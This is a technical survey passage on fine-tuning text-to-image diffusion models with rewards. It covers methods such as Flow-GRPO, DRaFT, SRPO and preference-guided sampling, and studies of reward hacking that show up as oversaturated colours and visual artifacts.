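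If four pictures have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their mean reward is 0.4. The squared differences from the mean average 0.02, so the standard deviation is about 0.141. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the denoising steps that produced the best picture more likely and those that produced the worst less likely, while the two average pictures have no effect. If all four had scored 0.4, the model would learn nothing from them.

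Every step of a picture gets that picture's advantage. Since the pictures come from a slightly older copy of the generator, p_old, the algorithm tracks how much the probability of each step has changed since then:

ρ_t = p_θ(x_{t−1}|x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1}|x_t, c)

and maximizes, averaged over pictures and steps,

min( ρ_t·A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) − β·KL

Here ε is a small limit (not the noise from before), and "clip" keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops growing once a step with an advantage of 1.41 becomes 1.2 times as likely as before, or a step with an advantage of −1.41 becomes 0.8 times as likely. Clipping keeps one lucky or unlucky batch from changing the generator too much.

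Sampling takes up much of the training time, so Liu and colleagues used only 10 denoising steps during training and kept the default 40 for the finished generator. Pictures made in 10 random steps have visibly blurred details and shifted colors, but the algorithm only needs their quality relative to others in the same group. On all three tasks, training became more than four times faster and reached the same reward. Using five steps did not reliably help and sometimes slowed learning.

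### Tasks with a checkable answer

Two of the three tasks have rewards that a program can compute. GenEval uses short prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes", and an object detector checks the result. For counting, the reward is 1 − |N_drawn − N_asked| / N_asked, so drawing three giraffes instead of four gives a reward of 0.75. In the text task, the prompt specifies the words on a sign, and the reward falls with each character that would have to change to match them. A sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" also gives 0.75.

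Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on each task, with groups of 24 pictures.

| Test | Original | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| GenEval, colors assigned to the right objects | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Text on signs | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| GenEval prompts with object types absent from training | 0.64 | 0.90 |
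| Five or six objects, after training on two to four | 0.13 | 0.48 |

Flow-GRPO's overall GenEval score is higher than those *Lens* lists for much larger production models, such as Qwen-Image (0.87) and HunyuanImage 3.0 (0.72). But Flow-GRPO's training prompts came from GenEval's templates, and the same detector produced both the training reward and the test score. The comparison therefore favors the model trained with Flow-GRPO.

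The last two rows are better evidence of a general skill, because the generator was not trained on those objects or numbers. It also improved on T2I-CompBench++, which has different objects and relations. Its score there rose from 0.29 to 0.54 for spatial relations and from 0.59 to 0.68 for numbers, but fell slightly for textures. The generator evidently learned something about position and number that transfers to other prompts, though its score of 0.48 for five or six objects is far below its 0.95 for ordinary counting.

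### The preference task

The third task used PickScore as the reward, and the score rose from 21.7 to 23.3. This result is harder to interpret than a correct count because no program can check whether a picture is attractive. Other automatic scorers also rated the new pictures higher, with ImageReward's average on a separate set of prompts, for example, rising from 0.87 to 1.28. But those scorers were trained on similar human choices and may share PickScore's biases. Without the KL penalty, the pictures for a given prompt became nearly identical whatever the starting noise, although the quality scores stayed high.

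Liu and colleagues also compared Flow-GRPO with fine-tuning on the best picture in each group, reward weighting, and DPO on the best and worst pictures. Flow-GRPO clearly beat all of them on both PickScore and GenEval, even when the other methods regularly took new pictures from the updated generator, so fresh samples alone don't explain its success. DPO with new pictures came second. DiffusionNFT later learned faster from finished pictures, which shows that training on individual steps isn't essential.

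### One reward for every step

Flow-GRPO prompted a lot of further research. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers since mid-2025, many of which try to assign credit more precisely. A picture may have a good layout because of its early steps and a deformed hand because of a late one, but training with a single advantage for the whole picture treats all these steps the same way.

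Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*, measured how often the final reward disagrees with the quality of individual steps. They compared denoising paths for 400 prompts, using a scorer that can judge noisy pictures. Of the steps the scorer rated as better, 37% belonged to the picture with the lower final reward, and of those it rated as worse, 44% belonged to the picture with the higher one. The overall rate is closer to 40% than to the "about half" that Luo and colleagues report, and some of the disagreements must be mistakes by the scorer. If the final reward carried no information about single steps, both figures would be around 50%.

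Crediting a denoising step for the effects of other steps doesn't bias the policy gradient. Over many pictures, good early steps are followed by both good and bad late steps, so the effects of the late steps average out. But this averaging requires many samples, and sampling takes most of the compute.

The most direct remedy is to let several pictures share the beginning of their denoising path. If two paths are identical down to step 6 and then separate, their difference in reward can only come from what happened afterwards. TreeGRPO and BranchGRPO build trees of such paths, and sharing the early steps also saves computation. G²RPO adds randomness at only one step per path, so differences between paths with the same starting noise come from that step. DenseGRPO has the network predict the finished picture at every step, scores each prediction, and credits the step with the change in score.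 This works less well at early steps, where the reward model has to judge blurry predictions.

Luo and colleagues keep the shared reward but treat several neighboring steps as one action. The ratio for such a chunk of k steps is the geometric mean of the individual ratios:

ρ_chunk = (ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_k)^(1/k)

GCPO groups denoising steps into the same chunk if the picture changes in a similar way during them. A step with an unusually high or low ratio then has less influence. With HPSv3 as the reward, GCPO raised the HPSv3 score of FLUX.1 [dev] from 13.80 to 15.24, compared with 14.90 for Flow-GRPO and 15.08 for DanceGRPO, a similar method. Treating all 16 steps as a single chunk gave 15.14, so dividing them into several chunks adds little.

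In a small study with 40 prompts, people chose the picture they preferred from three, one made by DanceGRPO and two by versions of GCPO. They chose a GCPO picture 72.5% of the time. Random choices would have given about 67%, so the study is weak evidence that people can see the improvement.

### How much noise, and at which steps

DanceGRPO appeared in the same month as Flow-GRPO, May 2025, and also turned the deterministic sampler into a random one. It uses the same amount of randomness σ at every noise level. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRECISE*, analyzed what this choice asks of the network. At each step, the network has to remove some extra noise to make room for the fresh noise. Relative to the noise reduction of an ordinary step, the extra amount is

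R(t) = σ_t² · (1 − t) / (2t)

With DanceGRPO's default of σ = 0.3, R is 0.5% at t = 0.9 and about 40% at t = 0.1. The sampler therefore barely varies the layout, which forms early, but disturbs the fine details at the end. Under Flow-GRPO's schedule, R is a²/2 at every noise level, or about 25% for a = 0.7.

The sampler's second problem is that its steps are finite. Suppose the network is perfect and only one picture is possible. A Flow-GRPO step of h = 0.1 from t = 0.5 should leave a noise level of 0.4, but the formula gives 0.415. A step from 0.2 to 0.1 leaves 0.131, almost a third too much. The network then has to continue from pictures noisier than the ones it saw in training at the same t.

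An earlier sampler, CPS, fixed the total. It builds the next picture from the predicted clean picture, some of the predicted noise and some fresh noise, in proportions that always add up to the right level. But its split between old and fresh noise doesn't follow from the equation that the sampler should be solving, and Zou and colleagues show that the pictures can end up with too little variation. Their own sampler, PRECISE, holds the predicted clean picture fixed during a step and solves the equation exactly under that assumption:

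x_{t′} = (1 − t′)·x̂₀ + t′·κ·x̂₁ + t′·√(1 − κ²)·ε, with κ = [ t′(1 − t) / (t(1 − t′)) ]^(η²/2)

Here t′ is the next noise level and η sets the amount of randomness, as the parameter a does in Flow-GRPO. The two noise terms always have a combined standard deviation of t′. As the steps get smaller, κ approaches 1 and the fresh noise shrinks.

Zou and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with each sampler for about three days. With 10 steps per picture, DanceGRPO reached a PickScore of 22.43, Flow-GRPO 23.24, CPS 23.67 and PRECISE 23.75. PRECISE needed 13% to 53% less training time to match the best earlier sampler, depending on the reward and the number of steps. With 30 steps per picture, PRECISE reached 23.42, close to DiffusionNFT's 23.35 after the same training time.

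Each result comes from a single training run, and all the measures are automatic scores. The ranking of the older methods is also unstable, since DanceGRPO slightly outperformed Flow-GRPO in Luo and colleagues' experiments on FLUX. The case for correcting the excess noise is stronger than the case for these rankings, because the error can be calculated directly.

MixGRPO limits the randomness by combining deterministic and random steps in the same denoising path. Only the random steps involve a choice, so training can skip the others, which saves computation.

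### When clipping fails

Clipping in GRPO relies on the ratio ρ_t staying near 1 unless the generator has changed a lot, which is only roughly true for Gaussian steps. If an update moves the mean of a step by d standard deviations, log ρ_t varies around −d²/2 instead of zero. With d = 0.5, a typical ratio is e^(−0.125), or 0.88. For a good picture, clipping applies only above 1 + ε, so the downward shift lets training continue past the point where it should stop. The standard deviation also differs between steps, so a single limit is too strict at some noise levels and too loose at others.

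GRPO-Guard corrects for this by normalizing the ratios and rebalancing the gradients across the denoising steps. Zou and colleagues used it in their experiments, so their comparison of samplers already includes that correction.

### Reusing old pictures

Flow-GRPO discards its images after each update, which is especially wasteful for hard prompts. If only one image in 200 is correct, the generator learns from it once and may not produce another for a long time.

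*OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores the best denoising path from each group in a buffer, with at most one path per prompt. When a stored prompt comes up again, the generator makes one fewer picture than usual and the stored path completes the group. Stored rewards decline over time, so newer paths gradually replace old ones.

The stored path comes from an older generator, p_off, which might have been more or less likely to produce it than the current one. Zhang and colleagues tried correcting for this by putting p_off in the denominator of ρ_t, but the ratio then also included all the changes since the path was stored, and clipping removed more than 40% of the reused samples. Their solution leaves ρ_t unchanged and multiplies the whole objective by p_old(path)/p_off(path), which reduced the share removed by clipping to 11.8%.

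The last few denoising steps also caused problems because their standard deviation is close to zero, so a tiny difference between the old and new generators greatly changes the probability. OP-GRPO therefore drops the end of a stored path and has the current generator finish the picture.

Zhang and colleagues' method needed, on average, 34.2% of Flow-GRPO's training steps to reach the same final performance. After 1,020 steps on GenEval, it scored 0.88 and Flow-GRPO 0.68, but their best scores were almost equal, at 0.96 and 0.95. Reusing stored samples therefore mainly makes training faster. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of stored samples to 25%, learning became even faster but less stable, and could diverge. The method's correction also doesn't account for stored paths being selected for their high rewards, so the update is probably not as unbiased as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

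### The order of training in production models

Companies that publish their training methods mostly start with supervised fine-tuning on selected pictures, continue with DPO, and leave online reinforcement learning until late. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes this order for Alibaba's image model. Alibaba used DPO for most of the preference training because it needs less compute and works with existing data, and used GRPO for small refinements. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three stages. Its DPO stage uses a large β, which keeps the generator close to the supervised version.

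*HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a longer pipeline from Tencent. Supervised fine-tuning came first, using better pictures in its later phases. DPO then reduced distorted shapes and visible artifacts, first with a large set of pairs and then with a smaller, better one. MixGRPO followed, with several reward models for style, composition, lighting and other qualities. Two further methods improved realism: SRPO, which uses the gradient of the reward, and ReDA, which moves the outputs toward a set of high-reward examples. Finally, Tencent trained the model to produce a picture in four to eight network passes.

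The order makes sense because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the generator already produces now and then, and supervised fine-tuning makes good pictures more common. DPO can remove common faults without generating new pictures at every update, which leaves fewer problems for reinforcement learning, the method that needs the most compute. However, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, warns that longer supervised fine-tuning makes pictures sharper but more conventional, and later stages then have less variety to choose from. A successful pipeline also shows only that its order works, and another order might work as well.

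Reinforcement learning has a larger role in the 2026 reports. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) goes directly from supervised fine-tuning to GRPO. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, describe full-scale GRPO training for the successor to Qwen-Image, with separate rewards for matching the prompt, aesthetics and portraits. They compute a separate advantage for each reward and then add the advantages, so a reward with a wide range of scores can't dominate the others.

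Several of their choices differ from the original Flow-GRPO recipe. Training on all 40 denoising steps made the pictures worse within a few iterations, so they trained on only some steps, mostly at high noise levels. They also skipped prompts for which all pictures got similar rewards. With classifier-free guidance during both sampling and training, the pictures eventually collapsed. Without guidance in either, the rewards kept rising, but the model gradually lost the ability to draw artistic styles and celebrities' faces. Using guidance only to generate the training pictures avoided both problems.

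Xu and colleagues trained one model to generate pictures and another to edit them, then merged the two. In the merging stage, a new copy of the base model, the student, makes pictures in its own way. At every point along its denoising path, it learns to match the velocity that the relevant specialist, the teacher, would have predicted there:

L = E[ Σ_n ‖v_student(x_{t_n}, t_n, c) − v_teacher(x_{t_n}, t_n, c)‖² ]

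Xu and colleagues found the merged model better than a single model trained on both tasks with all the rewards at once, but they support this only with example pictures.

The evidence for the pipeline as a whole is stronger. On a public website where people vote between anonymous pictures, the model's Elo rating for text-to-image generation rose from 1115 to 1193. This 78-point gain corresponds to an expected preference for the new version in about 61% of direct comparisons.

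## Using the reward's gradient, and steering at sampling time

Policy-gradient methods such as Flow-GRPO use only the reward model's final score. But most reward models are neural networks, so one can also compute how the score would change with a small change in each color value of the image. For a 512 by 512 image with three color values per pixel, that gives 786,432 numbers instead of one. Gradient methods pass this information back through the denoising steps to update the generator's weights.

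Methods that use the reward's gradient need a differentiable reward, which rules out human ratings and exact counts, though a substitute sometimes exists. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used an object detector's confidence scores to add strawberries to a fruit bowl or remove people from a market.

### ReFL

Xu and colleagues published ReFL in 2023 together with ImageReward. They first tested when a score becomes meaningful by predicting the finished picture directly from the noisy one at each of 40 denoising steps and scoring the prediction with ImageReward. Up to step 15, every prediction scored low. Good pictures began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the scores generally separated good from bad only after about step 30. The published curves use a single prompt with different starting noises, so the exact step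 probably varies.

ReFL therefore uses predictions only from the last ten steps. One round of training works like this:

1. Update the generator once with the ordinary denoising loss on a captioned picture from the pretraining data.
2. Take a prompt, draw fresh noise, and pick a random stopping point among the last ten steps.
3. Denoise to that point without storing anything for the gradient.
4. Run the network once more, this time storing what the gradient needs, and predict the finished picture.
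5. Score the prediction and change the weights in the direction that raises the score.

The first step includes a pretraining picture to slow overfitting to the reward. The stopping point is random because training on the last step alone was unstable and gave bad results.

People compared images from the fine-tuned models with images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 466 real users' prompts. ReFL won 58.8% of the time, fine-tuning on a filtered dataset won 55.2%, and reward weighting won 39.5%. The win rate of RAFT, which repeatedly retrains on the top-ranked images, fell from 49.9% after one round to 21.0% after three. Xu and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves with the same training settings, which may have suited some methods better than others.

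### Going further back

ReFL's gradient passes through one denoising step. For a deterministic sampler with x_{t−1} = f_θ(x_t, t), the gradient through the whole chain is

dr/dθ = Σ_t (∂r/∂x₀) · J₁ · J₂ ⋯ J_{t−1} · ∂f_θ(x_t, t)/∂θ, with J_s = ∂x_{s−1}/∂x_s

Each J describes how a small change in the picture before a step alters the picture after it. The final step's term contains no J, while the term for the first of 50 steps contains 49. If each J stretched the gradient by 20%, together they would make it about 7,600 times longer.

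Memory is the more immediate obstacle. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimate that backpropagating through Stable Diffusion's full sampling chain would need about a terabyte of GPU memory. Their method, AlignProp, reduces this to 15 gigabytes. It freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices (LoRA), with 800,000 weights instead of 800 million, which halves the memory. The remaining reduction comes from gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others, roughly doubling the computation per training step.

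DRaFT, by Clark and colleagues, uses the same two techniques. Both groups found that backpropagating through the full chain every time works badly. With AlignProp, it made the generator produce the same image for every prompt within two epochs. But the groups disagree about how far back to go. DRaFT raised Stable Diffusion's HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.303 by backpropagating through all 50 steps, to 0.343 with the last ten, to 0.350 with the last five and to 0.347 with only the last. AlignProp draws the number of steps at random between 0 and 50. This gave a score of 3.30 on its differently scaled version of HPSv2, compared with 3.14 for ten steps and 2.91 for one.

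The experiments differ in prompts, training length and other settings, so they don't settle the question. But the evidence that the gradient explodes is good. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) also measured it, and Clark and colleagues found that clipping the gradient to a small length helped 50-step training a lot but made no difference to one-step training. Clipping may also explain why DRaFT's one-step version was stable when Xu and colleagues' attempt was not, though the reason could also be the LoRA weights.

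A gradient through the last step alone can improve a picture's composition because every step uses the same weights, so a change learned at the end also affects the beginning. When Clark and colleagues used the new weights only for the last few steps of sampling, the pictures barely changed. The pictures changed substantially only when the new weights were used for at least 10 to 20 steps.

DRaFT-LV, the fastest version of DRaFT, adds a little noise to the finished picture several times, removes it in one step each time, and adds up the reward gradients. With two noised copies, it learned about twice as fast as the one-step version for about 10% more computation. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) points out that DiffusionNFT similarly adds fresh noise to finished pictures instead of following the sampler's path, and that DRaFT-LV has no explicit term to keep the generator near the reference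 model.

### Speed, and the reward model's mistakes

Training with the reward's gradient is much faster than training with policy gradients. On the same four GPUs, AlignProp reached a given HPSv2 score in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. Clark and colleagues report a speedup of more than 200 times over DDPO on the LAION aesthetic score.

However, the reward's gradient also makes the reward model's mistakes easier to exploit. A policy-gradient method can exploit a flaw only after a sampled picture happens to benefit from it, while the reward's gradient shows which pixels to change. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately by giving the generator prompts such as "mouse" and rewarding it when an image classifier labeled the result a cat. The generator learned to draw animals with the shape of a mouse but catlike textures.

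Ordinary preference scores have the same weakness. One-step DRaFT raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077 when trained on HPSv2, but by only 0.018 when trained on PickScore, so much of the first gain seems specific to the scorer. The fine-tuned generators also drew detailed pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Multiplying the LoRA weights by a number below one after training moves the generator partway back to the original. This remedy worked better than early stopping or a KL penalty.

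### SRPO

If late steps encourage overfitting to the reward, training on early ones might help, but a prediction from a very noisy picture is too blurry to score. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, avoid this by adding the noise themselves. Take a finished picture x₀ and known noise ε, and form x_t = α_t·x₀ + σ_t·ε. The network then removes only a small part Δ of the noise, and the formula subtracts the rest exactly:

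x̂₀ = [ x_t − Δ·ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − (σ_t − Δ)·ε ] / α_t

At 95% noise, with α_t = 0.05 and σ_t = 0.95, an ordinary one-step prediction multiplies the network's error by 19. With Δ = 0.025, this method, Direct-Align, multiplies it by 0.5. The result is clean enough to score, and the gradient passes through only one network call.

Shen and colleagues used it with PickScore as the reward, training on the noisiest quarter of the steps, the least noisy quarter, or all of them. Annotators then compared pictures from the three resulting models and marked which looked most oversaturated, smooth or lacking in detail. They marked the picture from the model trained on the least noisy steps clearly more often.

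SRPO adds a different reward. It scores each picture twice, once with words for a wanted quality such as realism added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted quality, and subtracts the second score from the first. If a reward model gives glossy pictures an extra half point regardless of the prompt, the subtraction removes it. The table shows results for FLUX.1 [dev], with HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2, as the reward model.

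| Version | HPSv2.1 score | Realism rated excellent | Overall rated excellent | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% | none |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 3.7% | 480 |
| Direct-Align, ordinary reward | 0.294 | 5.9% | 3.9% | 16 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% | 5.3 |

All four methods that raised the reward model's score lowered people's overall rating, while SRPO left the score unchanged and raised the rating more than fivefold. Since Direct-Align with the ordinary reward did no better than the others, most of the improvement must come from the relative reward. The comparison favors SRPO somewhat, because it trained specifically for realism, one of the qualities the annotators judged. SRPO also depends on words that are common in the reward model's training data. "Cyberpunk", which is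 rare in HPSv2's training data, improved the images little overall and caused some grid-like artifacts.

### Adjoint matching

None of these methods is designed to reach p*, the exact solution of the common objective. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding a KL penalty to each denoising step is not enough to reach p*, because training cannot change the distribution from which the sampler draws its starting noise.

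For example, suppose half of the starting noises always lead to plain pictures, while the other half lead to plain and striking ones equally often. The reward triples the weight of a striking picture. Originally, 25% of pictures are striking, and under p* the share would be 50%. But training can only reweight the pictures that each starting noise already leads to. The first half of the noises still give only plain pictures, and the second half now give striking ones 75% of the time, so the total is 37.5%. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise fixes the picture, and the best solution under the penalty is to change nothing.

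Their solution is to add enough randomness during fine-tuning that the finished picture no longer depends on the starting noise. They call this a memoryless schedule. In Flow-GRPO's formula for the randomness, this schedule corresponds to a = √2, about twice the usual 0.7.

Adjoint matching then turns the reward's gradient into an ordinary regression target. Let g_t be the gradient carried back from the finished picture to the noisy one at step t, and let u_θ be the change that fine-tuning makes to the sampler's direction, divided by σ_t. The loss is

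L = E[ Σ_t ‖u_θ(x_t, t, c) − σ_t · g_t‖² ]

The exact gradient would also include derivatives of u_θ, which take a lot of computation. Adjoint matching drops them and carries the gradient back through the reference model alone. According to *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026), the result is generally not the true gradient, but the optimal solution stays the same. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues report that the method kept the images diverse and also improved scores from preference models not used in training.

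### Choosing the best of N

The simplest way to use a reward model without changing the generator is to make N pictures and keep the one with the highest score. If a third of the pictures for a prompt are correct and the scorer recognizes them, choosing from four gives a correct one 80% of the time. Like reward weighting, selection rarely helps when very few pictures are correct.

Selection also limits the harm from a bad score. A picture can be chosen only if it is among the N samples, so selection can make it at most N times as likely as before. Gradient fine-tuning has no such limit. Xu and colleagues say they developed ReFL because generating the extra samples takes too much computation in practice.

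### Optimizing the starting noise

Instead of drawing many starting noises, one can improve a single one with the reward's gradient. ReNO does this for generators that need only one step. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, give its update rule, here with k for the round:

ε_{k+1} = ε_k + η · ∇_ε [ K(ε_k) + λ · r(G_θ(ε_k, c), c) ]

G_θ(ε, c) is the picture that the frozen generator makes from noise ε, η is the step size, and λ sets the strength of the reward. K is a regularization term meant to keep the noise close to the kind of noise the generator was trained on. With a one-step generator, each gradient passes through the network only once. DOODL, an earlier method, optimizes the noise through a full sampling chain. When Clark and colleagues ran it with 50 denoising steps and 20 updates, it took about 60 times as long as ordinary sampling.

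A reward model's flaws can affect the picture even when the generator's weights are frozen. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that ReNO can sexualize the people in a picture or change their apparent race or gender.

### Guiding each step with the reward

Reward-guided sampling applies the gradient during denoising. At each step it changes the predicted noise to

ε_guided = ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − s · σ_t · ∇_{x_t} r(x̂₀, c)

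where x̂₀ is the predicted finished picture and s the strength. Clark and colleagues note the difficulty: ordinary reward models have never seen the blurry predictions of the early steps. ReFL's finding that scores mean little before step 30 applies here too. If half of the possible pictures have a cat on the left and half on the right, the prediction shows two faint cats, which may score badly even though every finished picture would be good. A reward model trained on noisy pictures would avoid the problem, but then developers cannot use an existing scorer.

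### Preference-guided diffusion

Jiang and colleagues guide the sampler with a second generator instead of a reward model. Their method, PGD, briefly fine-tunes a copy of the generator with Diffusion-DPO, then combines both models' predictions at every step:

ε_PGD = ε_base + w · (ε_tuned − ε_base)

This is classifier-free guidance with preference in place of the prompt. Values of w above 1 amplify what the tuned model learned, so that model needs only light training and is less likely to overfit. Scores rose until w was about 6 and then fell.

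The variant cPGD fine-tunes two copies with the ordinary denoising loss, one on winners and one on losers:

ε_cPGD = ε_base + w · (ε_winners − ε_losers)

Neither copy is trained to get worse at anything, which avoids a problem with Diffusion-DPO, which tends to raise the error on the winner as well as the loser. The table shows percentage win rates against the original SDXL on 424 Pick-a-Pic prompts.

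| Version of SDXL | PickScore | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Average of six scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 71.7 | 67.9 | 65.8 | 66.3 |
| PGD | 78.8 | 73.6 | 69.3 | 69.4 |
| cPGD | 80.0 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 70.5 |
| PGD, merged into one model | 87.0 | 84.4 | 77.6 | 76.9 |

The advantage isn't universal. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 on another prompt set, PGD averaged 60.4%, slightly below Diffusion-DPO's 62.2%, while cPGD reached 68.3%.

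Jiang and colleagues also report that both methods can achieve higher rewards than Diffusion-DPO with a lower FID and more diverse pictures. They measure FID against the original SDXL's pictures, not real ones, so a low value means the generator has drifted little. They calculate FID and diversity from 25 prompts with 40 pictures each, which is a small sample for FID. Raising w too far made the pictures less natural and eventually chaotic.

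In a study with 20 people and 55 prompts, participants could choose up to three of six pictures. They chose PGD's pictures 45.5% of the time, cPGD's 33.0%, Diffusion-DPO's 29.5% and the original model's 18.9%. They preferred PGD to cPGD, although cPGD's automatic scores were slightly higher on SDXL.

The merged model in the table approximates PGD by moving the weights themselves, to θ_base + 6·(θ_tuned − θ_base), and takes no more compute to run than SDXL. Clark and colleagues scaled their weight changes down to undo overfitting, but the tuning here is so light that scaling the changes up sixfold helps.

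### Cost and access

The table compares the compute needed to deliver one picture with the compute needed for one ordinary generation. The figure for reward-guided sampling is a rough estimate that counts a backward pass as two forward passes.

| Method | Cost per picture | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp, SRPO, adjoint matching | 1×, after training | Generator's weights, differentiable reward |
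| Best of 16 | 16×, plus 16 scores | Finished pictures, any scorer |
| ReNO | About 3× per update, plus scoring | Weights of a one-step generator, differentiable reward |
| DOODL | About 60× | Generator's weights, differentiable reward |
| Reward-guided sampling | About 3× if used at every step, plus scoring | Generator's weights, differentiable reward |
| PGD | 2×, or 1× when merged | Generator's weights, preference pairs |
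| cPGD | 3×, or 1.4× when guiding only the first 10 of 50 steps | Generator's weights, preference pairs |

PGD can sometimes use guidance from another model. Jiang and colleagues used the models they had tuned from SDXL to improve KOALA, a different generator that works on the same compressed form of pictures, without training KOALA. They still needed access to KOALA's prediction at every step.

When a company keeps its weights closed and returns only finished pictures, outside users can use only best-of-N selection. They can choose with an open reward model, a closed vision-language model or their own eyes, but they pay for every rejected picture. The company can use all the methods in this section.

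## Reward hacking and loss of diversity

Every training method described so far raises a score that only estimates what people want. Reward hacking occurs when that score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Under *GARDO*'s stricter definition, a reward is hackable if a generator that maximizes it can do worse than the reference model on the true objective.

Under the exact solution of the common objective, a small error in the reward model can do a lot of damage. Suppose the reference model makes a natural picture and an oversaturated one equally often. People slightly prefer the natural one, but the reward model scores the oversaturated one 0.5 higher. The aligned generator then makes the oversaturated picture e^(0.5/β) times as often as the natural one, which is 1.6 times at β = 1 and 148 times at β = 0.1.

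Diversity can disappear even when the reward is perfect, because repeated reward weighting converges to a single picture. Researchers usually treat this as a form of reward hacking too, since each picture still scores well even though users keep getting the same one.

### What hacked pictures look like

The symptoms of reward hacking depend on the reward. Training on preference scores tends to produce vivid backgrounds and oversaturated color. Rewarding a generator for showing the right objects tends to produce bare scenes with the objects in the middle, where a detector finds them easily. In an example from *GARDO*, a generator trained only to write legible text puts the right word on a storefront, but the picture is noisy and the background is blurred.

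Ban and colleagues found two other problems in FLUX.2 [dev] after training it on a preference score and prompt checklists. It wrote garbled letters on a napkin although the prompt asked for no text. It also drifted toward photographic realism when the prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow. Rewarding requested content can also produce too much of it. When a prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, a generator trained with such a reward added a solid wooden horse on the table.

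### Janus-Pro under four rewards

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026; not the Hong of MaPO) compares several rewards on the same generator, Janus-Pro. Janus-Pro builds images from discrete visual tokens instead of by removing noise, so the details may differ for diffusion models.

They trained it for about 3,000 steps in each of four settings. One used HPSv2, and another used Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. A third used ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPSv2 with Grounding DINO.

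Each single reward improved the metrics it targeted but worsened others. With HPSv2, preference and aesthetic scores rose while scores for correct objects and meaning fell, and the metrics began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. With Grounding DINO or ORM, images matched the prompt better, but preference, aesthetic and technical quality scores fell. Combining the rewards gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images were still oversaturated.

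All four settings also produced structural artifacts, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why no reward prevented them, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with artifacts for the same prompt. They then checked which image each scorer scored higher, counting a tie as half correct.

| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Picture with artifacts higher | Accuracy |
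|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward, a vision-language scorer | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. HPSv2 is therefore no better than chance at this task, and the aesthetic score seems to favor the damaged pictures slightly. Grounding DINO and ORM fail because they give both pictures in most pairs the same score, although they are right about three times out of four when the scores differ. A detector that finds a person gives the maximum score whether the person has two arms or three.

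### A reward for clean pictures

Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward, the last row of the table, as a remedy. It scores a picture by asking the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the picture contains artifacts, then dividing the probability of "no" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The researchers left the model's weights unchanged and used a search procedure to improve the question's wording, repeatedly revising it based on the mistakes it caused on about 200 labeled pictures. The final version lists flaws to look for, such as blending errors and odd lighting, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The paper doesn't describe keeping the 200 labeled pictures separate from the test pairs, so the 80% may be somewhat too high.

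Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward helped in every setting. It raised the realism score of the smaller Janus-Pro model trained with HPSv2 from 0.45 to 0.58 on WISE, a benchmark where GPT-4o judges the images. But the model's aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, probably because the colors became less intense.

On the same benchmark, however, it is less clear that the smaller Janus-Pro was hacked. GPT-4o gave it only 0.36 for realism before any training, which is lower than the score of the supposedly hacked version. Either training helped overall despite the artifacts, or GPT-4o also fails to detect them. The larger Janus-Pro is a clearer case of hacking, since training with HPSv2 lowered its overall score and reduced its realism from 0.55 to 0.47. Humans did not evaluate the trained generators, so the question remains open.

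### What the KL penalty preserves

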